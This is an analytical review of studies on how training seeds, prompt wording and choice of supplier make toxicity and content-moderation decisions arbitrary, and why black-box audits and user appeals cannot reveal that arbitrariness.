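In January 2024, Gomez and colleagues tested the eight English-language toxicity classifiers with more than 3,000 downloads on Hugging Face, a site where developers share models. They chose two as references. One was the 355-million-weight version of RoBERTa that other researchers had fine-tuned on ToxiGen. The other was a smaller RoBERTa, with about 124 million weights, fine-tuned on Jigsaw's news and Wikipedia comments. Both are encoder models, small by 2026 standards, that turn text into numbers for a classifier and do not write text.

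The team then trained its own versions of each. For the ToxiGen models, it kept the settings from its 60-run search and changed only the seed. Each Jigsaw model was trained on 100,000 comments, which took over three hours, so the team trained only 20 and searched for settings less thoroughly. It tried four learning rates with a batch size of 8, picked the best, and raised the batch size to 32, the largest that fit in memory.

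After applying the tolerance, the team kept 35 ToxiGen models and 16 Jigsaw models. (The published version of the paper gives 18 for Jigsaw, but its appendix gives 17 under a looser tolerance. A looser tolerance cannot admit fewer models, so the preprint's 16 is more plausible.)

The main test used posts from four difficult datasets: ToxiGen, Social Bias Frames, DynaHate and HateXplain. ToxiGen and Social Bias Frames contain mostly implicit toxicity, without slurs or swearwords. People wrote the DynaHate posts to fool a classifier.

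| Test posts | ToxiGen models: pairwise disagreement | ToxiGen models: arbitrariness | Jigsaw models: pairwise disagreement | Jigsaw models: arbitrariness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 6.8% | 28.6% | 4.3% | 15.4% |
| DynaHate | 8.4% | 34.1% | 6.0% | 21.8% |
| Social Bias Frames | 8.7% | 35.7% | 7.2% | 24.4% |
| HateXplain | 8.0% | 31.9% | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| All four | 8.4% | 34.2% | 6.9% | 23.9% |

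Some figures differ slightly in the preprint. It reports 8.3% overall pairwise disagreement for the ToxiGen models, which is also the figure in the text of the published version, and 26.6% arbitrariness for the Jigsaw models on HateXplain.

Gomez and colleagues suggest that implicit toxicity may produce more arbitrary decisions, because both sets of models often gave conflicting decisions on Social Bias Frames. Their table gives little support for this, since the toxicity in ToxiGen is also mostly implicit, and ToxiGen has the lowest arbitrariness for both sets of models.

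Pairwise disagreement is the more relevant number for a platform that retrains its model once. Replacing one ToxiGen model with another would reverse about 8% of decisions on these posts.

### How the models divide over a contested post

The two averages together give a rough idea of how lopsided the conflicts are. Posts on which all models agree add nothing to pairwise disagreement, so the whole 8.3% comes from the 34.2% of posts that are contested. On those posts, the average pairwise disagreement is 8.3 / 34.2, or about 24%. Let p be the fraction of models that give the minority label. Then

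2p(1 − p) = 0.243, which gives p ≈ 0.14

On a typical contested post, then, about 5 of the 35 ToxiGen models (14%) gave a different label from the rest. The same calculation gives two or three of the 16 Jigsaw models.

This derivation assumes that every contested post divides the models in the same proportion, which is unlikely. The same two averages would result if 14% of all posts split the models almost evenly and, on another 20%, only one model disagreed with the rest. The minority would then average about 21% of the models on contested posts. The true average must lie between 14% and 21%, but the paper does not report how many posts produced each split.

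How evenly the models split on a post matters to the person who wrote it. Gomez and colleagues compare a contested decision to a judge flipping a coin. That comparison fits a post that splits the models 17 to 18. When 34 of the 35 models agree, nearly every training run would produce the same decision, and a user who got the other one was very unlucky.

### Posts about different groups

The datasets record which group each post is about, so Gomez and colleagues could compare arbitrariness across topics such as race, disability, and LGBTQ people. In both sets of models, classifications conflicted more often for anti-LGBTQ posts than for misogynist or misandrist ones.

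The ranking of the groups is better supported than the size of the differences or any particular figure. The paper's results section puts arbitrariness in the ToxiGen models at about 35% for anti-LGBTQ posts and 30% for misogynist or misandrist posts. It says the Jigsaw models were more than twice as arbitrary on racist posts as on misogynist or misandrist ones. But an earlier passage gives 38% for posts about race and 20% for misogynist or misandrist posts, without naming the models. Those figures don't match the ToxiGen results, where the second figure is about 30%, or the Jigsaw results, because 38% is slightly less than twice 20%. The paper's charts, including those in the appendix for looser tolerances, can't settle the exact percentages because they show the group results only as bars without printed values.

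A five-point gap could also be partly due to chance. If each group had 1,000 test posts, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be about four points. Chance is less likely to explain the larger differences among the Jigsaw models.

Even a real difference between groups may not result from the group itself. Gomez and colleagues pooled the four datasets for this comparison, so a difficult dataset that supplies more of the posts about race would raise the figure for race. They suggest that balanced training data may even out arbitrary decisions across groups, since ToxiGen has about the same number of examples for each group and the differences were smaller with the ToxiGen models. That is plausible, but the two sets of models also differ in size, starting weights, and amount of training data, so showing the effect of balance would require an experiment that varied only the balance.

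The groups are also those that the posts mention or target, not those that the posts' authors belong to, so the results do not show whether gay users, for example, receive more arbitrary decisions than other users.

Baldini and colleagues also found that the seed affects the gap in error rates between posts that mention religion and posts that don't. On HateXplain, changing the seed moved this gap by 0.15 or more for several pretrained models, not only for DeBERTa-large. That is as large as the difference among all 14 pretrained models they compared. A developer who trained each model once and chose the one with the smallest gap could easily be choosing it because of its seed. On Jigsaw the risk was smaller, because the seed moved the gap by at most 0.05, while the 14 models differed by 0.10.

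Larger models tended to have smaller gaps, but the relationship was too weak to make size a dependable remedy. The correlation between a model's size and its gap was −0.36 on Jigsaw and −0.19 on HateXplain. The largest model tested had 400 million weights, and the trend may not hold for much larger ones.

### Posts on which the annotators agreed

Some disagreement between models might reflect disagreement between people. To test this, Gomez and colleagues called a post unambiguous if all its annotators had given it the same label, and ambiguous otherwise. They compared the two kinds of post in ToxiGen, HateXplain, Measuring Hate Speech, and WikiDetox, which consists of comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages.

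The models gave conflicting predictions on both kinds of post. They conflicted more often on ambiguous posts, even though they were trained only on the annotators' majority label, which doesn't show how divided the vote was. Gomez and colleagues conclude that models introduce arbitrariness that human annotators do not.

The comparison between annotators and models is uneven because a larger group is more likely to include at least one dissenter. ToxiGen and HateXplain have three annotators per post, while there are 35 ToxiGen models. Suppose that 5% of annotators would disagree with the usual label for a post. Three annotators would all choose that label 86% of the time, but 35 would do so only 17% of the time. Many posts that count as unambiguous would probably have at least one dissenter if 35 people labelled them. Some posts in Measuring Hate Speech had only one annotator, so their labels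 could not show disagreement.

A fairer test would compare the disagreement rate between two models with the rate between two annotators on the same posts. The paper gives only the rate for models, so it does not establish that the models are less consistent than people.

WikiDetox provides better evidence because between 8 and 46 people labelled each comment. Agreement among at least eight people is a much stronger sign that a comment is clear, and the models still conflicted on some comments whose labellers agreed. Ambiguous content therefore probably doesn't account for all arbitrary decisions, although the experiment doesn't show how many have other causes.

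### Weak performance on unfamiliar posts

Most of the test posts came from datasets that were not used to train the models. The table below gives the accuracy of the two reference models on each dataset. The last column shows the accuracy of a model that gives every post the same label, calculated from the share of toxic posts in the whole dataset.

| Test posts | ToxiGen reference model | Jigsaw reference model | Same label for every post |
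|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 83.4% | 66.9% | 57.5% |
| DynaHate | 58.1% | 56.9% | 56.3% |
| Social Bias Frames | 64.1% | 62.4% | 53.2% |
| HateXplain | 67.8% | 65.9% | 59.4% |

On DynaHate, neither reference model does much better than one that ignores the text. No careful provider would deploy such a model for posts like these, so disagreements between its retrained versions are weak evidence about real moderation. These datasets also largely determine the overall result, since ToxiGen supplied only about 770 of more than 13,000 test posts, judging by the paper's margins of error.

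The annotators had also answered different questions. For ToxiGen, they rated how harmful a statement would be if a person or an AI system had written it. For Social Bias Frames, they judged whether anyone could find a post offensive, disrespectful, or toxic. Training a model on one standard may not determine how it classifies text under the other. Gomez and colleagues acknowledge that arbitrariness was higher when they applied models trained on one dataset to another.

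Weak performance does not fully explain the contested decisions. The retrained models averaged 85% accuracy on ToxiGen's own test posts, but 28.6% of decisions there were still contested, only about six points below the overall figure.

Relative to the number of errors, the seed mattered more on ToxiGen than on DynaHate. When two models disagree, exactly one of them is wrong, so if both have an error rate e and they disagree on a share d of posts, they are both wrong on a share e − d/2. On ToxiGen, an error rate of 15% and a disagreement of 6.8% mean that both models are wrong on 11.6% of posts. Retraining with another seed would therefore correct nearly a quarter of a model's errors, but introduce as many new ones. On DynaHate, if the retrained models are about as accurate as the reference, two of them are both wrong on about 38% of posts, and retraining would correct only a tenth of the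 errors.

Two ToxiGen models agree on about 93% of ToxiGen posts, which is not unusual for models of this type. *The MultiBERTs* (2021), the paper that introduced the 25 retrained versions of BERT, reports that pairs of fine-tuned models agreed on more than 90% of test examples similar to the training data in all but one of its general language tasks.

None of the four main datasets closely resembles the Jigsaw models' training data. The closest match is WikiDetox, a separate dataset that is part of the Jigsaw collection. On WikiDetox, all 20 Jigsaw models together had an arbitrariness of only 4.7% and a pairwise disagreement of 1.3%. The 40 ToxiGen models, whose training data did not resemble WikiDetox, had 26.5% and 6.3%.

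Gomez and colleagues say the figures are low because the Jigsaw training data include WikiDetox. But they trained on a uniform sample of 100,000 comments from a collection of 2.2 million, so the sample would include only about one in 22 of the WikiDetox comments. Most of the comments were probably new to the models but similar to what they had seen. If so, 4.7% is a fair estimate of arbitrariness for a classifier that has plenty of training data and works on familiar kinds of posts.

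That figure is still not negligible, because only 7.7% of WikiDetox comments are toxic. Suppose each model flags about that share, and when two models disagree, each is equally likely to be the one that flags the comment. Two models then disagree on 1.3% of all comments, and the first flags half of these, or 0.65% of all comments. That is about 8% of everything the first model flags (0.65 / 7.7). A platform that switched seeds would therefore reverse about one removal in twelve, while changing only 1.3% of its decisions overall.

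### The number of runs and the choice of models

Arbitrariness rises with the number of models compared, so the 34.2% from 35 ToxiGen models and the 23.9% from 16 Jigsaw models are not directly comparable. With only 16 ToxiGen models, Gomez and colleagues would have found arbitrariness between 23% and 33%, depending on how many of the disputed posts had only one model disagreeing with the rest. At the lower end, the apparent difference between the two classifiers would disappear. Pairwise disagreement shows a smaller difference, 8.4% against 6.9%.

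A second concern is that the models may not have been equally good. The tolerance applied only to error on the training posts and set only an upper limit, so it admitted models that fitted those posts much better than the reference did.

The test results largely resolve this concern for the ToxiGen models. Accuracy on ToxiGen's test posts ranged from 83.4% to 86.8% over all 40 runs, so even the worst run matched the reference model, which scored 83.4% and which developers had downloaded thousands of times. The best run classified about 26 more posts correctly than the worst, so a provider would have had only modest grounds for preferring one run over another.

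It is harder to argue that the Jigsaw models were equally good. Their test accuracy ranged from 92.8% to a reported 100%, and the top figure is difficult to believe because the human labels are noisy. Only 8.1% of Jigsaw comments are toxic, so a model that flagged nothing would score 91.9%, and the worst model was barely more accurate than that. The tolerance may have excluded it, but the paper gives no separate test scores for the models it kept. It also doesn't report how accurate the retrained models were on DynaHate, Social Bias Frames, or HateXplain. If some were clearly better on those datasets, a provider moderating that kind of post would have had a reason to choose them, and some of the conflicts would not be arbitrary.

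The exact tolerance made little difference. With all 40 ToxiGen models and all 20 Jigsaw models, arbitrariness rose only to 34.6% and 25.4%, respectively. The appendix swaps these totals between the two classifiers, but its figures for each dataset are consistent only with the order given here. Differences of a few tenths of a point mean little, because the paper's total falls to 34.0% with 38 ToxiGen models, even though adding models cannot remove a conflict from a fixed set of posts.

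Gomez and colleagues also kept the hyperparameters and the data split fixed. Their results therefore show that changing the seed alone can produce conflicting decisions, but not how its effect compares with that of other training choices. Adding equally good models from other splits or settings to the 35 could have raised arbitrariness but not lowered it. Pairwise disagreement could have risen or fallen.

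The models in the experiment gave only a toxic or non-toxic label, so the experiment does not show how many conflicts involve scores high enough for automatic removal. A platform that acts only on scores above 0.95 might see fewer conflicts than one that acts on scores above 0.5, but those conflicts could still make up a large share of its removals.

### Newer models and other languages

No direct replication on a newer fine-tuned moderation model appears to have been published by December 2026. Gomez et al. and Baldini et al. both worked only with English text, and their largest models had about 400 million weights. Platforms now use much larger ones. Retrained versions of a larger model may make fewer mistakes and so conflict less often, but this needs testing.

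*Model-Dependent Moderation* (2025) examines a related but different choice, which moderation system to use. It compares seven systems, including moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, general language models, and Google's Perspective API, on more than 1.3 million synthetic sentences about 125 groups. The systems often rated the same sentence very differently, especially for certain groups, so the choice of supplier matters. But the systems come from separate companies with different data, models, and definitions of hate speech, so the comparison doesn't show how much one supplier's decisions would change if it retrained its own model.

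*When Does Hate Transfer?* (2026) is the closest recent work to a replication. It fine-tunes LLaMA-3-8B, a model with 8 billion weights, to detect hate speech. The researchers trained a separate model for each of 14 languages, tested each one on all 14, and repeated the training with different random seeds. This extends the earlier work to a model more than 20 times the size of the largest RoBERTa, and to posts unlike the classifier's training data, where Gomez and colleagues found the most conflict.

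The study measures stability by the mean and standard deviation of F1 across runs. These do not show whether the runs make the same decisions on individual posts. Comparing the runs' labels for each test post would show this, and would require no further training if the researchers have kept the predictions.

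## When a language model applies a written policy

A platform can also moderate without training a classifier on labelled posts. It puts its written policy and a post into the prompt, the text that a large language model receives as input, and the model returns a verdict. *Policy-as-Prompt* (Palla, Redondo García and colleagues, 2025) describes this design. When a rule changes, the platform edits the prompt and needs no new labels or training run.

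A platform that doesn't train its own model has no training seed to pick, but it makes other choices that can be just as hard to justify. For example, a platform that bans racist slurs but exempts journalism must choose a base model, and several may do equally well in its tests. It must also choose between wordings of the rule that mean the same thing, such as "Remove slurs unless the post reports or condemns them" and "Slurs are banned. Reporting and condemnation are exempt." It may add examples of past decisions. It also sets the sampling temperature, which controls how random the output is, and a threshold if it uses scores instead of plain verdicts. Any of these choices could decide whether a news report that quotes a racist chant stays up.

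The wording of a policy matters more in a prompt than it did in annotators' guidelines. Palla and colleagues point out that a large labelled dataset evens out some misunderstandings of the policy, whereas a prompt has to convey every nuance by itself. The platform also may not control the whole prompt. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) describes layers of instructions that take priority over a platform's rules, so a change in those layers could alter verdicts even if the platform's text stays the same.

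### Sampling randomness and choices fixed before deployment

A language model computes a score for each possible next word and then picks one, partly at random. The temperature T sets how strongly the pick favours high scores. If "remove" scores higher than "keep" by d, and these are the only options, then

P(remove) = 1 / (1 + e^(−d/T))

If the model's score for removing a post is 0.85 higher than its score for keeping it (d = 0.85), it removes the post 70% of the time at a temperature of 1 and 94% of the time at 0.3. At a temperature of 0, it always picks the higher-scoring verdict. Many newer models write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, so a different word early on can lead to a different verdict.

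This randomness shows up when someone submits the same post twice. The base model, prompt, examples, threshold and training seed stay the same between submissions, so this test doesn't reveal their influence.

The two sources of disagreement can be separated exactly. Let p be the probability that one particular system removes a post, and let q be the average of p over all the systems that the platform could equally well have deployed. If someone picks two of these systems at random and runs each once, the chance that their verdicts differ is

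2q(1 − q) = 2 × (average of p(1 − p)) + 2 × (variance of p)

The first term is the disagreement of each system with itself, which resubmission reveals. The second comes from the choices fixed before deployment.

Suppose that half of the acceptable prompts lead to removal of the news report 90% of the time, and the other half 10% of the time. Two random systems then disagree with probability 0.50, of which 0.18 comes from sampling and 0.32 from the prompt. If the platform sets the temperature to 0, half of the prompts always remove the report and half never do. The sampling term falls to 0 and the prompt term rises to 0.50, so two random systems disagree as often as before. The deployed system now makes the same decision about the report every time, but that decision still depends on which prompt the platform chose.

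Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, measured sampling randomness in a related task, the refusal of harmful requests. Larsen gave 876 such requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion weights, using four temperatures and five seeds. These seeds controlled sampling, not training. Another model labelled each response as a refusal, partial help or full compliance. Depending on the model, 18% to 28% of requests received more than one label across the 20 settings. (A figure of 32% from the same study is for one model, Llama 3.1 8B, with a different model doing the labelling.)

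Across the five seeds at a temperature of 1, an average of 19.4% of requests received more than one label. At a temperature of 0, where the seed should have had no effect, the average was still 7.8%. Larsen attributes this to labelling noise and probably to hardware rounding differences. These percentages don't carry over to moderation, where the output is usually a short verdict rather than a long response that another model must classify.

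### Prompt multiplicity

*From Model Multiplicity to Prompt Multiplicity* (Ganesh, 2025) introduced the term "prompt multiplicity" for cases where different prompts perform about equally well overall but produce significantly different individual outputs. *Rethinking Hallucinations* (Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, 2026) then adapted the existing measures to compare prompts instead of models. In the adapted version, ambiguity is the share of questions whose answer depends on the prompt.

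They tested 16 models on eight sets of factual questions. For Med-HALT, a set of multiple-choice medical questions, they changed only the order of the answer options. Llama 2 13B Chat was right about 35% of the time, and its accuracy varied by less than half a percentage point between orders, but its answer changed on about 60% of the questions. A model that is wrong this often may be guessing, and a question with several options leaves more room for disagreement than a choice between removing and keeping a post. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, ambiguity was between 17% and 23% for the largest model of each family.

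In a study closer to moderation, Palla and colleagues used GPT-4o mini to sort users' requests for music playlists into policy categories, and rewrote the policy in several styles. The model was 78.90% accurate with a version that had altered punctuation and 78.97% accurate with a more concise one, a difference well within chance. The two versions still led to different labels for some requests, but the published comparison gives accuracy by category and doesn't show how many labels changed.

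Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, tested newer models on real posts from the social network Bluesky. They set the temperature to 0 and supplied the policy at four levels of detail, from bare definitions of each label to the full guidelines and rules. Gemma 4, an open model with 31 billion weights, gave 95% of 1,000 randomly chosen posts the same status (flagged or not) at every level. Qwen 3.5 did so for 96% of them.

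Those figures are large relative to the number of posts that break the rules. The human annotators found violations in only 2.7% of the random posts. Gemma 4's precision and recall imply that it flagged about 40 of the 1,000 posts under the full policy, while about 50 changed status at some level of detail. At least as many posts changed status, then, as were flagged. Not all of these changes were arbitrary. Detailed rules roughly halved the flagging rates and brought the models closer to the human annotators, so a platform would have good reason to include such rules.

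Performance was less help in choosing between rules and examples. On 1,000 posts that Bluesky had already moderated, Gemma 4 had an F1 score of 0.92 with the full written policy and 0.91 with short label definitions and ten typical past decisions per label. But it gave the same label both times to only 82.4% of the posts. Some changes were between neighbouring labels, such as pornography and suggestive cartoons, and might not affect what users see. However, the model labelled 27 posts as safe with the written policy and as violations with the examples. The human annotators agreed with the written-policy label on 22 of them.

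*Case as Judge* (2026) proposes a system that relies on precedents, partly because small changes in a policy's wording can change decisions on the same content. Its operators would change the policy by relabelling stored cases. This makes decisions depend less on wording, but selecting the cases is another choice made before a user posts.

Text unrelated to the policy can also change the labels. *Hateful Person or Hateful Model?* (2025) assigned personality types to four language models and asked them to detect hate speech. The labels varied with the personality, but on some datasets they contradicted the human labels more than 70% of the time. Most of these prompts performed so badly that a platform that tested them would have rejected them.

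### Different models, same content

Neil Fasching and Yphtach Lelkes examined the choice of supplier in *Model-Dependent Moderation*. They built 958,500 hateful sentences by combining "all" or "some" with one of 125 groups, a hostile phrase and, in most cases, a call to exclude or harm the group. They added positive and neutral sentences as controls. They set the temperature to 0 wherever a system allowed it, so sampling should explain little of the disagreement between systems.

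The average score for the hateful sentences ranged from 0.514 for Google's Perspective API to 0.943 for Mistral's moderation service. For sentences about "woke people", Mistral's service averaged 0.943 and OpenAI's 0.417. For 98 of the 125 groups, the systems' average scores had a standard deviation above 0.2. Scores differed most for positive sentences about controversial groups. Sentences praising "alt-right members" averaged 0.957 with Mistral's service and 0.000 with GPT-4o.

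Fasching and Lelkes inferred from the outputs that the services also use different thresholds. OpenAI's flags sentences that score above about 0.40, and Mistral's flags those above 0.629. Because each company uses its own scale, a gap between average scores doesn't show how many verdicts would change if a platform switched supplier. The researchers deliberately gave the general language models no definition of hate speech, so some of the conflicts reflect different rules rather than different applications of one rule.

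Majumdar and colleagues removed that difficulty by giving every model the same detailed policy. The table shows the models' F1 scores.

| Model | Random posts | Posts Bluesky had moderated |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.60 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| Qwen 3.5 | 0.52 | 0.92 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 0.41 | 0.92 |

Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.5 have the same score in both columns, so a platform has no reason to prefer either based on these results. On the moderated posts, their agreement over labels was 0.78, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Some of the disagreements affected whether a platform would act on a post at all, because Qwen 3.5 labelled many posts safe that Gemma 4 labelled rude.

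Two of the researchers then judged which model had made the better decision in each conflict. When Gemma 4 had labelled a post sexual and Qwen 3.5 had labelled it pornographic, they preferred Gemma 4's decision in 89% of cases, which is a good reason to choose that model for sexual content. When one model had labelled a post rude and the other had labelled it safe, the researchers agreed on the better decision only 40% of the time, so even a careful comparison would not have shown the platform which model to use for those posts.

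In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) also found that agreement depends on the type of content. Six language models judged AI-written answers, not users' posts. Of the questions, 56 concerned violence, crime and similar harms, and 300 concerned automated decisions and advice in regulated fields such as finance. The researchers measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and about 0 for chance-level agreement. When the models judged whether English answers were safe, alpha was 0.60 for the questions about violence, crime and similar harms and −0.04 for the others.

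The models still gave matching verdicts 74% of the time in the second group, mostly because several of them called nearly everything safe. Claude Haiku 4.5 called most answers unsafe, on the grounds that a language model should not give such advice. A more precise policy might resolve this disagreement about the standard itself.

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also reworded the answers in the second group in ten styles and had each model judge them again. GPT-4o mini's safety verdicts matched 98.9% of the time, but alpha was only 0.13, again because it rarely called anything unsafe. The models ran at their default temperatures, so the differences in verdicts reflect both the rewording and random sampling.

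### Stronger models and fine-tuned guard models

More accurate models can disagree with each other less, but the maximum (twice the error rate) is still high for recent models. Judging by its precision and recall, Gemini 3.5 Flash flagged about 30 of the 1,000 random Bluesky posts and contradicted the human annotators on just over 20. Another model with the same accuracy could disagree with Gemini on more than 40 posts, which is more than Gemini flagged.

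Some evidence suggests that newer or larger models are also more stable. In the tests by Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi, Llama 3 8B Instruct was about as accurate on Med-HALT as the older Llama 2 13B Chat, but its ambiguity was about half as high, at 31%. *Guarding the Meaning* (2025) tested guard models, which are language models fine-tuned to detect unsafe content, and found that the safety scores of smaller models varied more when the researchers paraphrased the text.

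The Bluesky results are less encouraging. GPT-5.6 Terra did worse on random posts than both open models in the table, and its labels matched Gemini 3.5 Flash's less often than Gemma 4's did. A more capable model also can't settle a question that the policy leaves open, such as how crude a remark must be to count as rude.

Fine-tuning a language model for moderation reintroduces the training seed as a source of arbitrary decisions. It can also make the model less able to adapt to a different policy. Under Bluesky's policy, Llama Guard 4, which Meta fine-tuned for its own safety categories, had an F1 score of 0.24 on random posts, compared with 0.44 for a general model from the same family.

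*Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) introduces a guard model and cites the generally low standard deviations of its F1 scores across three training seeds as evidence of consistent performance. But models with similar scores can still make different decisions, as Zhou and colleagues' runs on BoolQ showed.

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have compared a large guard model's decisions post by post across training seeds. The effect of equally accurate policy wordings on current models' decisions about real posts also seems untested, since Majumdar and colleagues changed how much of the policy the models received as well as its phrasing. A platform that uses a commercial base model cannot run the seed experiment, because only the developer could retrain the model.

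## Why querying a deployed model cannot reveal the arbitrariness

A platform that rents its base model knows its own prompt, but an outside auditor or a user usually knows less and can only send posts to the deployed system and read its answers. Researchers call this a black-box audit. Gomez and colleagues write that arbitrary decisions are "impossible for humans to identify, accuse, and appeal" by probing a deployed model, because the decisions depend on choices made during training. They cite a legal article by Emily Black and colleagues for this claim but don't set out an argument. Elsewhere, they say that multiplicity becomes visible only when someone compares several models.

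Their sentence also covers "normatively incorrect" moderation, but that part is overstated, since anyone can find wrong decisions by sending the model posts that people have already labelled. The claim holds for arbitrary decisions, and a thought experiment with two providers shows why.

### Two providers with the same model

Suppose providers A and B both deploy a model f, which removes the news report that quotes a racist chant. A's training pipeline produces f with any seed. B's pipeline produces f with half of all seeds and, with the other half, a model g that is just as accurate but leaves the report up. The removal is therefore stable at A, with a conflict ratio of 0, and arbitrary at B, with a conflict ratio of 0.5.

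An auditor sends the same first post to providers A and B. Both run f, so their answers match. The auditor may choose each later post based on earlier answers, but those are the same for both providers, so the next post and its answer will be too. However many posts the auditor sends, the records for A and B will be identical, so any rule for turning a record into a verdict must give both providers the same verdict. If f answers partly at random, as a language model can, the records may differ by chance, but A and B are equally likely to produce any given record.

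Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, propose treating audits as hypothesis tests, in which the auditor presumes something about a system and checks whether the evidence is strong enough to reject it. Suppose the auditor presumes that the pipeline is stable. A test that wrongly rejects this in 5% of audits of A, whose pipeline is stable, also rejects it in exactly 5% of audits of B, whose pipeline is not. The test is therefore no better at detecting instability than accusing 5% of providers at random.

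B would still differ from A if it fixed its seed. With the seed set to 42, B's pipeline may return the same model every time, but 7 would have been an equally good choice, and the argument concerns the range of models that B could just as well have deployed. The argument also holds when neither provider is perfectly stable, as long as both pipelines can produce f and they differ in how often they produce something else. If B trained only once, it has never seen g, so it may know no more than the auditor does.

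### A single draw

The auditor's problem resembles estimating a variance from one measurement. For n measurements x₁ to xₙ with average x̄, the usual estimate is

s² = Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² / (n − 1)

When n is 1, the numerator and denominator are both zero, so the formula is undefined. An auditor who sends a million posts gets a million answers, but they all come from a single draw of the seed, so they can't show how much decisions vary from one seed to another.

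*The FID Lottery* (2026) measures the size of this mistake in image generation. Its main experiment trained 25 versions of one image model with different seeds and generated 10 sets of images from each. FID is a standard score for how closely generated images resemble real ones. Retraining moved the score 3.2 times as much as generating new images from a fixed model did. A researcher with only one of the 25 models would have seen only the smaller variation and might have mistaken it for the total variation.

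Prior knowledge can fill part of the gap. By Bayes' rule, the auditor should multiply the prior odds that a pipeline is unstable by

P(answer | unstable pipeline) / P(answer | stable pipeline)

Suppose that unstable pipelines remove the news report in half of their runs, and that a stable pipeline is equally likely to always remove it or never remove it. A removal then has a probability of 0.5 in both cases, so the ratio is 1 and the auditor learns nothing from it. Now suppose the auditor knows, from earlier retraining of other companies' pipelines, that only 10% of stable ones wrongly remove a post as clear as this. The ratio becomes 5, and a removal raises even odds that the pipeline is unstable to 5 to 1, a probability of 83%.

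The auditor would reach the same 83% for provider A, whose pipeline is stable. The figure also depends on the assumed 10%. If annotators often label quoted slurs as hate speech, many stable pipelines will remove the report, and bad labels will be a more likely cause of its removal than an unlucky seed.

### More queries, explanations and copies

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) argues that queries alone are not enough, partly because there are far too many possible inputs for a finite number of queries to guarantee anything about a system without further assumptions. Arbitrariness would stay hidden even without this limit. An auditor who could send every possible post and record every answer would have a complete description of f, but A and B would still share f.

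Casper and colleagues recommend two further kinds of access. With white-box access, auditors can examine the model's weights and internal calculations. This helps them find failures they would miss with ordinary test posts, but if A and B have identical weights, auditors still cannot tell them apart. With what the paper calls outside-the-box access, auditors also receive material about the pipeline, where A and B differ, such as the code, training data, hyperparameters and internal test results.

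Cen and Alur use the same multiplicity to argue for black-box access as the minimum for any audit. Because one dataset or training procedure can lead to many different models, they argue, only the trained model itself shows how the deployed system behaves. This is a good reason to query a model to learn what it does, but the queries can't show what an equally good model would have done. Cen and Alur accept that queries can't show how developers worked or whether they followed good practice, though they think full access to the training pipeline is often unnecessary.

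Explanation tools have the same limit. SHAP, a widely used one, hides different combinations of words in a post and estimates how much each word contributed to the score. For the news report, it might show that a slur in the quoted chant contributed most. The result would be the same at A and at B, because SHAP only sends f more queries.

SHAP's explanations can also change from one run to the next, which an auditor might mistake for a sign of arbitrary decisions. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) separates two causes of these changes by varying the training seed while holding SHAP's seed fixed, and vice versa. Retraining the model generally changed the explanations more on two small datasets, while SHAP's randomness changed them more on two larger ones. An auditor with access only to the deployed model can vary only SHAP's seed, so any changes the auditor sees come from SHAP.

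Casper and colleagues point to evidence that a language model's justifications for its answers tend not to match how it reached them. Even a faithful justification would describe only the deployed model, f.

An auditor might instead train copies of the deployed model. Suppose the auditor collects f's labels for 100,000 posts, trains 20 copies on them with different seeds, and finds that the copies disagree on some posts. The labels are the same whether they come from A or B, so the copies will disagree about equally often in both cases. Their disagreement reflects the auditor's own training procedure and the gaps in the collected labels, and it shrinks as the copies match f more closely. If every copy matches f on 99% of posts, no two copies can disagree on more than 2%, even if half of B's seeds would have produced a very different model.

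### What a user can learn from an appeal

The journalist who wrote the news report can submit it again, and the platform will remove it again. If they cut the quotation, the new version will stay up. They would see both results whether the platform firmly applied a rule against quoting slurs or B had drawn a seed that gave f.

Even where the law gives users a right to appeal, they can learn from the outcome whether a decision was correct, but not whether it depended on the seed. If the platform runs f again, it will get the same answer. If a human reviewer restores the report, the journalist learns that the removal was wrong, but a stable pipeline trained on poor labels would have made the same mistake. If the reviewer upholds a removal, it may still have been arbitrary, because an equally accurate model might have missed the violation.

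A litigant could catch the coin-flipping judge in Gomez and colleagues' analogy by bringing the same case several times and getting different rulings. A moderation model's coin toss happens once, during training, and every later submission of the post gets the result of that one toss. (Sampling at a temperature above 0 adds a fresh toss each time, and resubmission can reveal only that one.)

Comparing posts with other users helps only a little. If a colleague's nearly identical report stayed up, that suggests the deployed model treats similar posts differently. But every run of the training pipeline might produce a model that treats those two posts differently in the same way, so the comparison can't show that the removal was arbitrary.

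### What black-box audits find

Queries work well for finding errors and bias in a deployed model. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) audited five commercial moderation services with about five million queries. The audit started with labelled posts from four datasets, each balanced between hateful and harmless posts. The table shows results for two of them: Civil Comments, whose comments are longer and mostly explicit, and ToxiGen, whose hateful statements are mostly implicit.

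| Service | Civil Comments: harmless posts flagged | Civil Comments: hateful posts missed | ToxiGen: harmless posts flagged | ToxiGen: hateful posts missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon Comprehend | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google Natural Language | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft Azure | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective API | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

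(OpenAI's last figure is doubtful. The paper gives the service an accuracy of 70.3% on ToxiGen, which on a balanced dataset implies that it missed about 54% of hateful posts.)

These large differences would matter to a platform choosing a supplier. The error rates also limit how often an equally accurate retrained version could disagree with a service, since the two can disagree on at most twice the share of posts that the service gets wrong. For the Civil Comments posts, that limit is 15.6% for Amazon and 60.2% for Google, and Google's is too high to be very informative.

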